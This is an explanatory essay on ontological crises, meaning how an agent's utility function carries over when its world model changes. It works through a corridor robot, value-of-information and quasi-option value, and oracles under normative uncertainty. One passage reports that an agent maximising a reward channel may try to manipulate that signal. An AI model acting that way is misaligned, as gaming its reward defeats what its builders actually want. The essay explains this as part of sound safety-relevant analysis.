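# Whether gathering evidence can settle which interpretation of an agent's values is correct

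## What happens to a goal when the agent's world model is replaced

In decision theory, an agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose its actions, the agent needs a model of the world, and its goal usually concerns things in that model, such as coins, atoms or other people. An agent that keeps learning may one day replace its model with a better one that represents those things differently or leaves them out. It then faces an ontological crisis, in which it still has its goal but no longer knows what the goal requires. There are often several ways to translate the goal into the new model, and an agent that acts on the wrong one may be unable to undo the action. Waiting to gather more evidence makes sense only if the evidence could bear on which interpretation is right, and in some cases it is hard to see how any evidence could.

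### Utility functions and world models

Decision theorists write a goal down as a utility function. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, this is a function that assigns a real number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more valuable outcomes. An agent that cannot be sure what an act will lead to takes a weighted average, the expected utility of the act:

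$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$ and $P_A(o)$ is its probability if the agent performs act $A$. Suppose a walker thinks rain is 60% likely. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Most contemporary decision theorists treat utilities as a measure of what the agent prefers, though the philosopher John Broome uses them to measure what is objectively better.

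The formula requires a list of outcomes, which comes from the agent's world model, or ontology. This model is the set of states and entities the agent uses to describe and predict its surroundings. If the agent replaces the model, it also loses the old list.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent can use its model of the atoms to work out how well it is doing. Suppose its model is then replaced with a quantum one. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and the new model may not refer to them at all. Without them, the agent cannot calculate the temperature that its utility depends on, so it cannot evaluate the outcomes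 it predicts, even though its predictions are better than before.

How such an agent would respond depends on how it was built. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and whose world model consists of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the inputs it was written to take, so it throws an error and the robot crashes.

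*Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, describes a failure that is harder to notice than a crash. The agent in it wants as much diamond as possible, has unlimited computing power, and can consider only hypotheses in which the world consists of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it concludes that they come from an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics. It then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the supposed universe outside the simulation, and it could not detect the mistake from its own calculations.

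Defining the goal over the agent's inputs would avoid this problem, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about changes in the environment. The reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

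People have a version of the same problem. Dai observes that in everyday human world models, oneself, other people and inanimate matter are basic kinds of thing, and pain is attached to a person rather like a label, but physics contains no such label. In practice, people keep the everyday model and their values, and use physics where they need better predictions. Dai doubts that this will keep working if minds can one day be copied or merged. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human case, but Dai thinks it is a mild one at most, since removing gods from a world model that also contains oneself, other people and matter doesn't change it much.

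### The corridor

De Blanc also works through a small example. A robot believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end.

The robot then discovers that the corridor has five squares. Its sensors are poor but good enough to detect this, because when it starts from the left end, it sees the right end after four steps instead of the three its old model predicted. De Blanc's intuition is that it should go on to stand at the right end. He mentions one rival answer, "stretching plausibility a bit", which is to stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected. This has some logic, since that square is the fourth from the left, as the right end was in the old corridor. But hardly anyone would choose it,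 because the right end is a landmark that the robot can see and that its goal mentions by name. De Blanc's general method for translating goals from one model to another also returns the right end.

So the goal survives, but the example is too easy to show what a hard case looks like. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) opens with the complaint that descriptions of such crises typically use examples where it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve them.

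If we change de Blanc's example slightly, it no longer has an obvious answer. Suppose the robot's goal is to stand on square 3 of its four squares, counting from the left. Two descriptions pick out that square in the old model, and no one had any reason to choose between them. In the new model, the two descriptions no longer pick out the same place.

| Description of the goal | Corridor of four squares | Corridor of five squares |
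|---|---|---|
| Third from the left | square 3 | square 3 |
| Second from the right | square 3 | square 4 |

Each of these two answers is a reading, meaning a candidate interpretation of what the old goal requires in the new world model. Other readings are possible. For example, old square 3 lay two thirds of the way from the first square to the last, and a reading that kept this proportion would pick a point between squares 3 and 4 in the new corridor. But two readings are enough to show the difficulty. The robot has no landmark to help it choose between them, because squares 2, 3 and 4 look alike to it. It can always tell which square it is on by counting steps from a wall, so its uncertainty is about what the goal requires, not about its location.

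Now suppose the robot must permanently anchor itself to one square. Standing on the correct square has utility 1 and standing anywhere else has utility 0. If the robot gives probability $p$ to "third from the left" and the rest to "second from the right", anchoring on square 3 has an expected utility of $p$ and anchoring on square 4 has an expected utility of $1-p$. At $p = 1/2$, it has no reason to prefer either square. It could instead delay anchoring, which loses some utility but keeps both squares available. Keeping them available has what economists call option value, but only if the robot might learn something in the meantime that would change its choice.

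That calculation treats $p$ like the walker's 60% chance of rain. The walker will soon see whether it rains, but it is much less clear what the robot would have to see to learn that "third from the left" had been the correct reading.

### Three ways of being unsure

One reason a robot may not know where to stand is that it lacks facts about the world. It may have lost count of its steps, or the corridor may have a sixth square that its model leaves out. De Blanc distinguishes uncertainty about which state the world is in, given a model, from uncertainty about which model is correct, but adds that one might want to drop the distinction. In either case, the robot can find out by walking to a wall and counting squares.

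The robot may also not know what its designer wants, or what she meant when she wrote the goal. If she wrote "square 3" because the power socket is two steps from the left wall, the robot belongs on square 3 of the new corridor as well. If she wanted it near a door at the right end without blocking the way, it belongs on square 4. Her intention is a fact about her, so the robot cannot discover it by moving up and down the corridor, but she could tell the robot, or it could find her notes.

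The remaining possibility is that the robot knows all of this and is still unsure how the goal applies. This could happen if the designer simply pointed at the third of four squares on a plan, with no particular socket or door in mind, and never considered that there might be five. The robot could then have a perfect map of the corridor and a transcript of every thought she had that day, and still not find an answer in either.

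The diamond example in LessWrong's article also raises a question that evidence doesn't settle. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it learns that carbon-14 atoms have two more of them than ordinary carbon atoms. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds but weighs more. The agent then has the relevant physics, but this doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. The article compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of whether people should care about chimpanzees a lot. Even if everyone knew and agreed on the facts about chimpanzee brains and abilities, people could still disagree about whether a mind with only some of the parts of a human mind belongs in a category they formed by thinking about whole human minds.

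*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a related argument about AI systems trained on human preferences. It claims that "helpfulness" is a different concept in a world full of AI-generated misinformation than in a world without it, so collecting new preference data will not repair the system, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. This conclusion seems too strong, since people who live through a change can also learn new words and form preferences in them. But the argument does identify the right kind of problem, which is that the old categories don't determine what to do with the new cases, and more data of the old sort can fail to fix that.

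The border between the last two kinds of uncertainty is not sharp. If the robot asked the designer who never thought about five squares, she might say "square 4" without hesitating. She may be reporting something that was already true of her, or she may be deciding on the spot. Which it is depends partly on what one thinks a correct reading has to be faithful to.

### What a reading would have to be faithful to

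De Blanc writes that people build things because they expect them to be useful, so the goals they give artificial agents should be things they want to see accomplished. On this view, the correct interpretation of a robot's goal is the one that fits its designer's intention, regardless of the robot's own inclinations. This standard suits machines but does not carry over well to humans, who have no designer in the relevant sense. Evolution is the nearest candidate, and Dai remarks that it was neither particularly benevolent nor farsighted.

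A different standard is the agent's own dispositions, meaning what it does and would do in various circumstances. Leonard Savage and others proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility relative to some world model, so one can try to infer the goal from the behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) warns that one may be able to assign a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts purely at random, so a good fit does not prove that the agent has that goal. Still, dispositions can favour one reading. Suppose one robot always reached its square in the old corridor by going to the right wall and taking one step back, while another reached the same square by counting two steps from the left wall. Observers who saw only where the robots stopped could not have told them apart, but in the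 new corridor the first will stop on square 4 and the second on square 3.

One might instead ask what the agent would endorse on reflection, once it understood the new world model. This is closer to how people treat their own values. Someone who learns a surprising fact about animal minds usually reflects on what to think of it rather than consulting her past habits. On reflection, the agent might favour either square. It might also reject a reading that the other standards support, for instance because the choice looks arbitrary. Dai points out that many people are averse to moral arbitrariness and would want any translation of their values to be principled enough to avoid it.

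These standards can support different interpretations of the same robot's goal. If the designer had the socket in mind but the robot has the habit of stepping back from the right wall, square 3 fits her intention better, while square 4 better fits the robot's dispositions. Further facts about the corridor cannot settle which square is correct until someone specifies which standard is meant.

Even then there may be no correct reading. Newton's followers used the single word "mass" where the theory of relativity distinguishes proper mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which grows with speed. The two are almost equal at the speeds Newtonians dealt with, so their practice gave no ground for preferring either. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that there is no determinate fact about which of the two they meant. As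 Michael Devitt summarises the view in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), the Newtonian word partially refers to both. "Square 3" is the same kind of case, because behaviour in a four-square corridor gives no ground for preferring one reading, just as Newtonian practice at low speeds gave none.

W. V. Quine went much further than Field. He held that there is no fact of the matter even about whether a speaker's word for rabbits refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts. If he was right, the robot's goal was indeterminate before it found the fifth square. But the corridor example depends only on Field's modest claim that some of an old theory's terms are indeterminate between two successors that no one using the theory had to distinguish.

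Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, gives a good reason not to expect this everywhere. He grants that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong to the definition of its terms, but argues that this imprecision normally does no harm because the terms still have definite referents. The same is true of the robot while the corridor has four squares, since both descriptions lead to the same place. The fifth square makes the imprecision matter, but only for some goals, as de Blanc's original version shows.

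Dai raises the bleaker possibility that no translation of human values is acceptable. A commenter under his post replied that the problem instead looks underdetermined, because too many translations fit and there is too little to choose between them. The robot has this second problem, since both of its readings preserve everything the goal required in the old corridor. If no standard favours either reading, $p$ is not the probability of anything. The robot could then wait indefinitely without learning which reading was correct, though it might learn that its designer had chosen one.

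## How much a delay is worth when evidence may arrive

Whether the robot should delay anchoring itself depends on how much better a choice it expects to make later than now. Suppose for now that it makes sense to give each interpretation a probability. Statisticians and economists have a well-developed theory of what waiting is worth in such cases.

### The value of information

An agent has to choose an act $a$ without knowing which of several hypotheses $h$ is true. It can act at once, or it can first receive a signal $e$, such as the result of an experiment or the answer to a question. The value of information (VOI) is the expected utility of choosing the best act after the signal, minus the expected utility of the best act chosen now:

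$$VOI = \sum_{e} P(e)\,\max_{a}\sum_{h} P(h\mid e)\,U(a,h)\;-\;\max_{a}\sum_{h} P(h)\,U(a,h)$$

The first term is the value of the agent's best act given what it would believe after each possible signal, averaged according to how likely each signal is. The second term is the value of its best act given what it believes today.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this difference is never negative for an agent that maximises expected utility. The proof is short. Let $a^*$ be the best act on present evidence. Whatever signal arrives, the agent can still perform $a^*$, so its best act after the signal is at least as good as $a^*$:

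$$\max_{a}\sum_{h} P(h\mid e)\,U(a,h)\;\ge\;\sum_{h} P(h\mid e)\,U(a^*,h)$$

We then average both sides over the possible signals, weighting each signal by $P(e)$. The left side becomes the first term of the formula. Since $\sum_e P(e)P(h\mid e) = P(h)$, the right side becomes the second term, the present expected utility of $a^*$. The first term is therefore at least as large as the second, and they are equal only if some single act would be among the best after every signal that might arrive.

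*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) retells the puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer that Good was answering. A bettor is considering a horse named Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus much else. If a probability is only a relation between a statement and some evidence, both figures are correct, and it is hard to say why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to bet at least as well as with less. Several people had reached similar results before him, including the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

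The theorem applies to free information. Its proof assumes that the agent will update its beliefs correctly, then choose the best act, and that gathering the information will not change anything relevant. Skyrms states these assumptions explicitly in *The Value of Knowledge*.

### The permanent post

If the correct square has a payoff of 1 and each reading has probability 0.5, acting now has an expected payoff of 0.5. Suppose the robot can instead search its designer's office for her notes. The lost time lowers the payoff by $c$, and the notes will favour the correct reading with probability $q$, whichever reading that is. The robot then gives probability $q$ to the reading that the notes favour and anchors itself on the matching square, so waiting has an expected payoff of $q - c$.

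If the search costs 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Accuracy of the signal | Expected utility of waiting | Compared with acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 worse |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | the same |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 better |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 better |

An accuracy of 0.5 means that the signal is irrelevant. If the robot waited for a thermometer reading from the corridor wall, for instance, it would make the same guess as before and lose 0.1 because of the delay. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, since the reading itself is worth exactly zero and the loss comes entirely from the delay.

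### When a signal is worth nothing

A signal has no value if it is independent of which interpretation is correct, as the thermometer is. Then $P(h\mid e) = P(h)$ for every signal $e$, and the robot's beliefs don't change.

A signal can bear on which interpretation is correct and still have no value, because nothing it could reveal would change the act. An example adapted from Hosiasson shows this. The chance that a face-down card is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13. Suppose that 25 of the 52 cards have a mark on the back and 5 of those are court cards, which leaves 7 court cards among the 27 unmarked ones. Looking at the back changes the probability whether or not there is a mark. But someone offered an even bet would bet against a court card before looking, and would do the same after looking in either case. Looking is therefore worth nothing for this bet, though it could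 be worth something at other odds.

The same thing happens in the corridor if the robot starts out fairly confident. Say it gives probability 0.9 to "third from the left", and the notes are 80% accurate. If they favour the other reading, its confidence drops a lot, to about 0.69, but square 3 is still the better bet. Neither result would change the robot's choice, so the search is worth nothing even if it has no downside.

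More signals of the same kind can help in this second case. If a second search is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first, both searches will favour "second from the right" with probability 0.1. If they do, the robot's confidence in "third from the left" falls to 0.36 and it switches to square 4. The chance of this switch raises its expected utility from 0.9 to 0.928, so the two searches are worth 0.028 together, although either alone is worth nothing. No number of thermometer readings would have this effect, so an agent whose evidence has not yet changed its decision needs to know whether that evidence is weak or irrelevant.

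In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note from the 1920s published long after his death, Ramsey (1990) finds a positive gain from learning a proposition unless it is irrelevant, so his treatment has only the first kind of worthless signal. This is because he assumed that the agent could adjust its act continuously, so that even a slight change in probability would call for a slightly different act. The robot has only two sensible squares to choose from, and small changes in its beliefs do not change its choice.

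How much a signal is worth thus depends on the decision as well as on the signal, but some signals are better than others for every decision. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), the statistician David Blackwell proved that several ways of defining this ordering agree. One signal is more informative than another if an agent can do at least as well with it whatever the available acts and payoffs are. This holds exactly when one could produce the second signal by adding noise to the first. For example, notes that are 80% accurate are less informative than notes that are 90% accurate, because reversing the verdict of the better notes at random one time in eight would produce the worse ones. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way, and which of them is worth more depends on what the agent has to decide.

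The signal also doesn't have to be an observation. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain. Skyrms extends it further, to an agent that only thinks about a subject. The theorem still holds if the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as learning, which requires its present probability for each hypothesis to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. So the formula doesn't rule out waiting for a philosophical argument. But the agent must expect that thinking will tend to move its probabilities toward the correct answer, and it is easier to see why searching an office would do that.

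### Delay and irreversible choices

The robot's problem resembles one in economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, asked how an official should decide whether to develop wild land when development is irreversible and its future benefits are uncertain.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. There are two periods. In the second, the land will bring a benefit $B_2(0,\theta)$ if it is still wild and $B_2(1,\theta)$ if it has become farmland or a town, where $\theta$ is unknown at first. An official who develops now gets the expected value of $B_2(1,\theta)$ in the second period and can do nothing about it. If she preserves the land and then learns $\theta$, she can take whichever benefit is larger. If she preserves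 it and learns nothing, she can only take the option that is better on average. The difference between these last two cases is the quasi-option value (QOV):

$$QOV = E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\,B_2(1,\theta)\}\big]\;-\;\max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\,E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\}$$

Quasi-option value has the same form as the value of information, an average of maximums minus a maximum of averages, so it can't be negative either. But the official gets it only if she has left the land alone. Likewise, the designer's notes are useless to a robot that has already anchored itself. Fisher therefore calls quasi-option value a conditional value of information.

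Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, base a partly hypothetical example on the discovery of a perennial wild relative of maize in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might use the plant to produce a perennial crop, but only if its habitat survives. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25% chance that preservation brings a future benefit and a 90% chance that development does. The expected future benefits are $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion, about four times as much, for development. The quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion, so the official should leave the land alone unless the immediate benefits of developing it exceed those of preserving it by more than that amount. An official who replaced every unknown with its average would develop the land for any immediate gain.

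It is sometimes better to make an irreversible choice now than to put it off. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend Arrow and Fisher against a critic, A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused the quasi-option value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be. In the corridor, notes that are 80% accurate raise the expected utility of waiting from 0.4 to 0.7, so the quasi-option value is 0.3. Subtracting the 0.1 lost by waiting leaves waiting 0.2 better than acting now. If the notes were only 55% accurate, the quasi-option value would be 0.05, which is less than the loss from waiting, so the robot should anchor itself at once. The robot has an all-or-nothing choice, as the official does in the simple model. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that some of the conclusions change when there are many possible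 levels of development.

All of this assumes that the information arrives whether or not the official develops the land. Sometimes only development can provide it, which strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann mention offshore oil, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to extract. The corridor could be like this if the designer had no opinion about five squares until she saw a robot standing in the wrong place. A single robot could not use her reaction, because it would already have anchored itself. But if she had a hundred robots in a hundred such corridors, it would make sense to let one go first.

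The official has to be able to learn something, whichever way the information comes. The OECD's chapter on quasi-option value lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher makes the same point about business investment. A firm that can put off building a factory holds something like a call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, and waiting has value only because the firm will know more about prices by then. Without learning, the two terms of the quasi-option value are equal, so their difference is zero.

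### Why keep several options open?

It may still seem prudent to keep both squares available. An agent that doesn't know what its goal requires might value flexibility for its own sake, without expecting any particular signal. The economist David Kreps gave the standard account of such a preference. In Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it. Someone who knows what she will want cares only about the best item, so for her a menu of fish and steak is worth no more than a menu of whichever she prefers. Kreps allows the larger menu to be strictly better than either smaller one. A person with this preference, if it satisfies certain conditions, behaves as if she were unsure what her tastes will be when the time comes to choose. In its simplest form, the value of a menu $M$ is

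$$V(M) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,\max_{x\in M} u(x,s)$$

where $s$ stands for the tastes she might turn out to have.

The position of the maximum matters here. It stands inside the sum because she will know her tastes when she picks an item. If she had to pick without knowing them, the value of the menu would be

$$\max_{x\in M}\sum_{s} P(s)\,u(x,s)$$

which is just the expected utility of the best single item. Adding another item that is no better than this one then adds nothing. The same holds for the robot if we let $s$ stand for the correct reading. A menu with only square 3 on it is worth 0.5, and so is one with only square 4. A menu with both is worth 1 if the robot will learn the correct reading before it chooses, and 0.5 if it won't. Flexibility is worth nothing when the uncertainty remains unresolved at the moment of choice.

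However, Kreps's agent learns what it wants, which need not be what its old goal required. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini extended his model in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), showing that, with a richer set of choices, an agent's preferences between menus reveal an essentially unique set of future preferences that it seems to consider possible. Nothing in the model makes any one of these preferences correct. This suits problems such as conservation. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) uses uncertainty about future preferences to argue for conserving things like biodiversity, and it would be odd to object that future people's preferences might be incorrect.

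Suppose the robot knows that a random fault in its circuits will leave it tomorrow with a strong inclination towards one of the two squares. If the aim is to satisfy whatever inclination it has tomorrow, keeping both squares open is worth 1. If the aim is to be faithful to its original goal, keeping them open is worth only 0.5, because the fault is independent of the correct reading. The online essay *Value uncertainty* similarly distinguishes uncertainty about what someone's values will be from uncertainty about what they would be if her beliefs improved. It treats better ontologies as relevant to the second kind, and includes misinformation and hormonal changes among the things relevant only to the first. An agent that expects to feel surer after a delay should therefore ask what will make it surer, since it may otherwise accept the delay for a change in its preferences that it mistakes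 for a discovery.

### Facts that are worth learning while the reading stays open

So far, the robot has known everything about the corridor except what its goal requires there. In practice, an agent in an ontological crisis is usually also unsure about the world, which can give it a good reason to wait even if it learns nothing about which reading of its goal is correct.

Suppose the robot gives probability 0.5 to the possibility (F) that it miscounted its steps and the corridor has four squares, not five. Reading A is "second from the right" and reading B is "third from the left". Each has probability 0.5, whether or not F holds. The robot can anchor itself on square 3 (act X) or on square 4 (act Y).

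If F holds, both readings pick out square 3, and X has a payoff of 10 while Y has a payoff of 0. If F doesn't hold, the readings pick out different squares. This time the payoffs are less extreme than 1 and 0, because on reading B a robot one square off in the longer corridor is still of some use. The table also assumes that payoffs are comparable across the two readings.

| | Reading A | Reading B |
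|---|---|---|
| F holds: act X (square 3) | 10 | 10 |
| F holds: act Y (square 4) | 0 | 0 |
| F fails: act X (square 3) | 0 | 6 |
| F fails: act Y (square 4) | 10 | 4 |

If the robot acts now, X has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 6 = 6.5. Y has 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.5, so the robot should choose X.

Suppose the robot first walks to the wall and counts the squares. If there are four, it chooses X and gets 10. If there are five, X is worth 3 on average and Y is worth 7, so it chooses Y. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5, so counting is worth 2. Yet the robot has learned nothing about which reading is correct. In the five-square case, it anchors itself on square 4 while still giving each reading a probability of 0.5.

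Now suppose the robot learns the reading but not the number of squares. If B is correct, X is worth 8 and Y is worth 2. If A is correct, both are worth 5. X is among the best acts either way, so learning the reading is worth nothing to the robot, and its expected utility is still 6.5. In the earlier version, where the fifth square was certain, learning the reading with certainty was worth 0.5. Neither piece of information is better for every decision, so Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank them.

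If the robot learns whether F holds and whether A or B is correct, it gets 10 when F holds, 10 when F fails and A is correct, and 6 when F fails and B is correct. Its expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9.

| What the robot learns before choosing | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5 |
| The correct reading only | 6.5 |
| Whether F holds | 8.5 |
| Both | 9 |

Learning the reading is worth nothing on its own but 0.5 once the robot knows the fact, so the order of inquiry matters. Suppose asking the designer lowers the robot's payoff by 0.6 and counting doesn't lower it at all. A robot that counts and always asks can expect 8.4, less than it would get by counting alone. If it counts first and asks only when it finds five squares, it loses the 0.6 half the time and can expect 8.7. The online sequence *Moral uncertainty* proposes using the value of information in this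 way to decide which moral or empirical questions to look into first and how much time and money to spend on them.

In the example, a robot that counted the squares did much better than one that acted at once, but only because it learned a fact about the corridor. Its probability for reading A stayed at 0.5, so it would be wrong to conclude from the gain that more waiting will eventually reveal which reading is correct. An agent that has given up on learning the correct reading may still have a good reason to delay an irreversible act. Without the designer's help, the robot can raise its expected utility from 6.5 to 8.5 by counting, though it can't reach 9.

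## When an answer about values seems not worth having

When the robot was sure that the corridor had five squares, learning the correct reading for certain raised its expected utility from 0.5 to 1. That calculation treated the reading as one more unknown fact, like the number of squares. It assumed that the robot has a settled rule for choosing under uncertainty, that the readings measure utility on a common scale, and that the robot has thought of all of them. If any of these assumptions fails, the value of an answer can change a great deal, and even a perfectly reliable answer that takes no effort to get can seem not worth having.

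### What a foundation should pay for a moral argument

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend the natural approach in their book *Moral uncertainty* (2020), which is distinct from the online sequence of the same title. They define moral information as anything that ought to change someone's confidence in a fundamental moral claim, whether an argument, an experience or an intuition. They calculate its value with the same formula as for any other information.

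One of their examples is a foundation with $10 million to give away. Its leader can buy bed nets against malaria, which provide one extra year of healthy life (a quality-adjusted life year, or QALY) for every $100. Or she can fund campaigns that persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Every $100 spent on the campaigns lets 3,800 hens live outside cages. She is 99% sure this change for the hens has no moral value, and gives the other 1% to the view that it is worth a hundredth of a QALY per hen.

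The nets would provide 100,000 QALYs. The campaigns would help 380 million hens, which is worth 3.8 million QALYs if the unlikely view is correct and 38,000 in expectation. On her present beliefs, she should buy nets.

Suppose she could find out which view is correct. She will probably learn that the hens' conditions don't matter, buy nets as planned and gain nothing. But there is a 1% chance that she will switch to the campaigns and do 3.7 million QALYs' worth of extra good. The expected gain is 37,000 QALYs. Providing that many with nets would cost $3.7 million, so she should be willing to pay up to that much for the answer.

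Philosophy doesn't offer certainty, so the book repeats the calculation for less reliable sources. If the majority opinion among philosophers is correct 90% of the time, learning it is worth about $2.3 million to her. At 75% it is worth about $300,000. At 70% it is worth nothing, because even an opinion in the hens' favour would raise her confidence only to 2.3%, and she would still buy nets.

The probabilities are invented, as the book acknowledges, but the method does not depend on them. However, it requires the leader to be certain how to choose under risk. She is unsure how much a hen's life outside a cage is worth, but takes for granted that she should maximise expected value.

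### Rita's oracle

Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, removes that certainty. Rita owns a sticker worth 32 units of utility. She can keep it (Pass) or trade it for a bet on a fair coin (Gamble). The bet wins her a mug worth 96 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its expected utility is 48, so she should take it according to the standard theory.

Some decision theorists think that it can be rational to turn down such bets. In risk-weighted expected utility, a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, one starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well:

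$$REU = u_0 + r(p_1)(u_1-u_0) + r(p_2)(u_2-u_1) + \dots$$

With $r(p)=p$ this is ordinary expected utility. Rita's alternative is $r(p)=p^2$, which gives less weight to uncertain improvements. The bet is then worth (1/2)² × 96 = 24, so she should keep her sticker.

Rita is sure that one of the two theories is correct and gives each a probability of one half. An oracle offers to tell her which, for free, before she decides. If she accepts, she will bet if the standard theory is correct and keep the sticker if the other one is. She therefore has a 1/4 chance of 96, a 1/4 chance of 0 and a 1/2 chance of 32. This has an expected utility of 40 and a risk-weighted value of (3/4)² × 32 + (1/4)² × 64 = 22.

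| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 |

Asking the oracle comes last on average, five points behind betting without asking. A more sophisticated average would not help, since both theories rank asking below betting. Under any rule that follows the two theories when they agree, Rita should refuse the answer. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because the theorem covers only agents who are certain to maximise expected utility, and Rita might learn from the oracle that she shouldn't.

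Russell traces the fault to the cases each column covers. The 40 for expected utility includes the cases where risk-weighted utility is correct. In those cases Rita is right to keep her sticker, but the calculation still counts this as a missed chance of 48. It makes little sense to judge her by expected utility in cases where it is the wrong standard.

The repair is to use each theory only for the cases in which it is correct. If $V_i(A)$ is the value of act $A$ according to theory $i$, the two rules are

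$$\text{unconditional: } \sum_i P(V_i\text{ is correct})\,V_i(A)$$

$$\text{conditional: } \sum_i P(V_i\text{ is correct})\,V_i(A\mid V_i\text{ is correct})$$

If expected utility is correct, asking the oracle leads Rita to bet, which is worth 48. If risk-weighted utility is correct, it leads her to keep the sticker, which is worth 32. The conditional average is 40, more than the 36 for betting without asking. The values of betting and passing stay the same, because their outcomes do not depend on which theory is correct.

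Conditional averaging is one of a family of rules. Russell proves that, under some technical assumptions, an agent always values learning the correct theory if and only if it ranks acts by combining such conditional verdicts and gives every live theory some influence, even if only to break ties.

The same repair works when the disagreement is about what is good rather than about risk. In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, Podgorski imagines an angel giving a woman called Heloise a closed box. The angel tells her that opening the box will be good, and she knows that the angel is honest and understands what is good. The box contains one of two rare creatures, and she is evenly split between two theories of value. Under each theory, releasing one creature is worth 1 and releasing the other is worth −2, but the values are swapped between the theories.

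Heloise thinks each creature is equally likely to be inside, so either theory gives opening the box a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. The unconditional average is therefore also −0.5, and by that measure she should leave the box shut. But whichever theory is correct, the angel has put in the creature that theory counts as good, so the conditional average is 1. If a devil had brought the box and honestly promised that opening it would be bad, the unconditional average would still be −0.5, but the conditional average would be −2.

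Podgorski uses the pair of boxes to argue against philosophers who think only uncertainty about facts should affect what someone ought to do. Heloise's beliefs about which creature is inside are the same in both cases, so if only those beliefs matter, she should treat the boxes alike. These philosophers could instead use only her beliefs conditional on the true theory of value. But then someone confident in a false theory would have to act on predictions he thinks are almost certainly wrong.

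### The two rules in the corridor

The difference matters for the robot because an oracle would make its final position depend on which reading is correct. Suppose the corridor has five squares, the two readings are equally likely, and the robot will anchor itself wherever the oracle's answer implies. Under "third from the left", only square 3 has value, and the robot will end up there half the time. Under "second from the right", only square 4 has value, and the robot will end up there the other half. The oracle is therefore worth 0.5 under each reading, so its unconditional average is also 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

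With conditional averaging, the robot is sure to reach square 3 if "third from the left" is correct and square 4 if "second from the right" is correct, so the oracle is worth 1.

Unconditional averaging does even worse if the robot initially favours one interpretation. If it gives probability 0.9 to "third from the left", the oracle will send it to square 3 with probability 0.9, and the unconditional average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

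| Probability of "third from the left" | Anchor on square 3 now | Oracle, unconditional | Oracle, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 1 |

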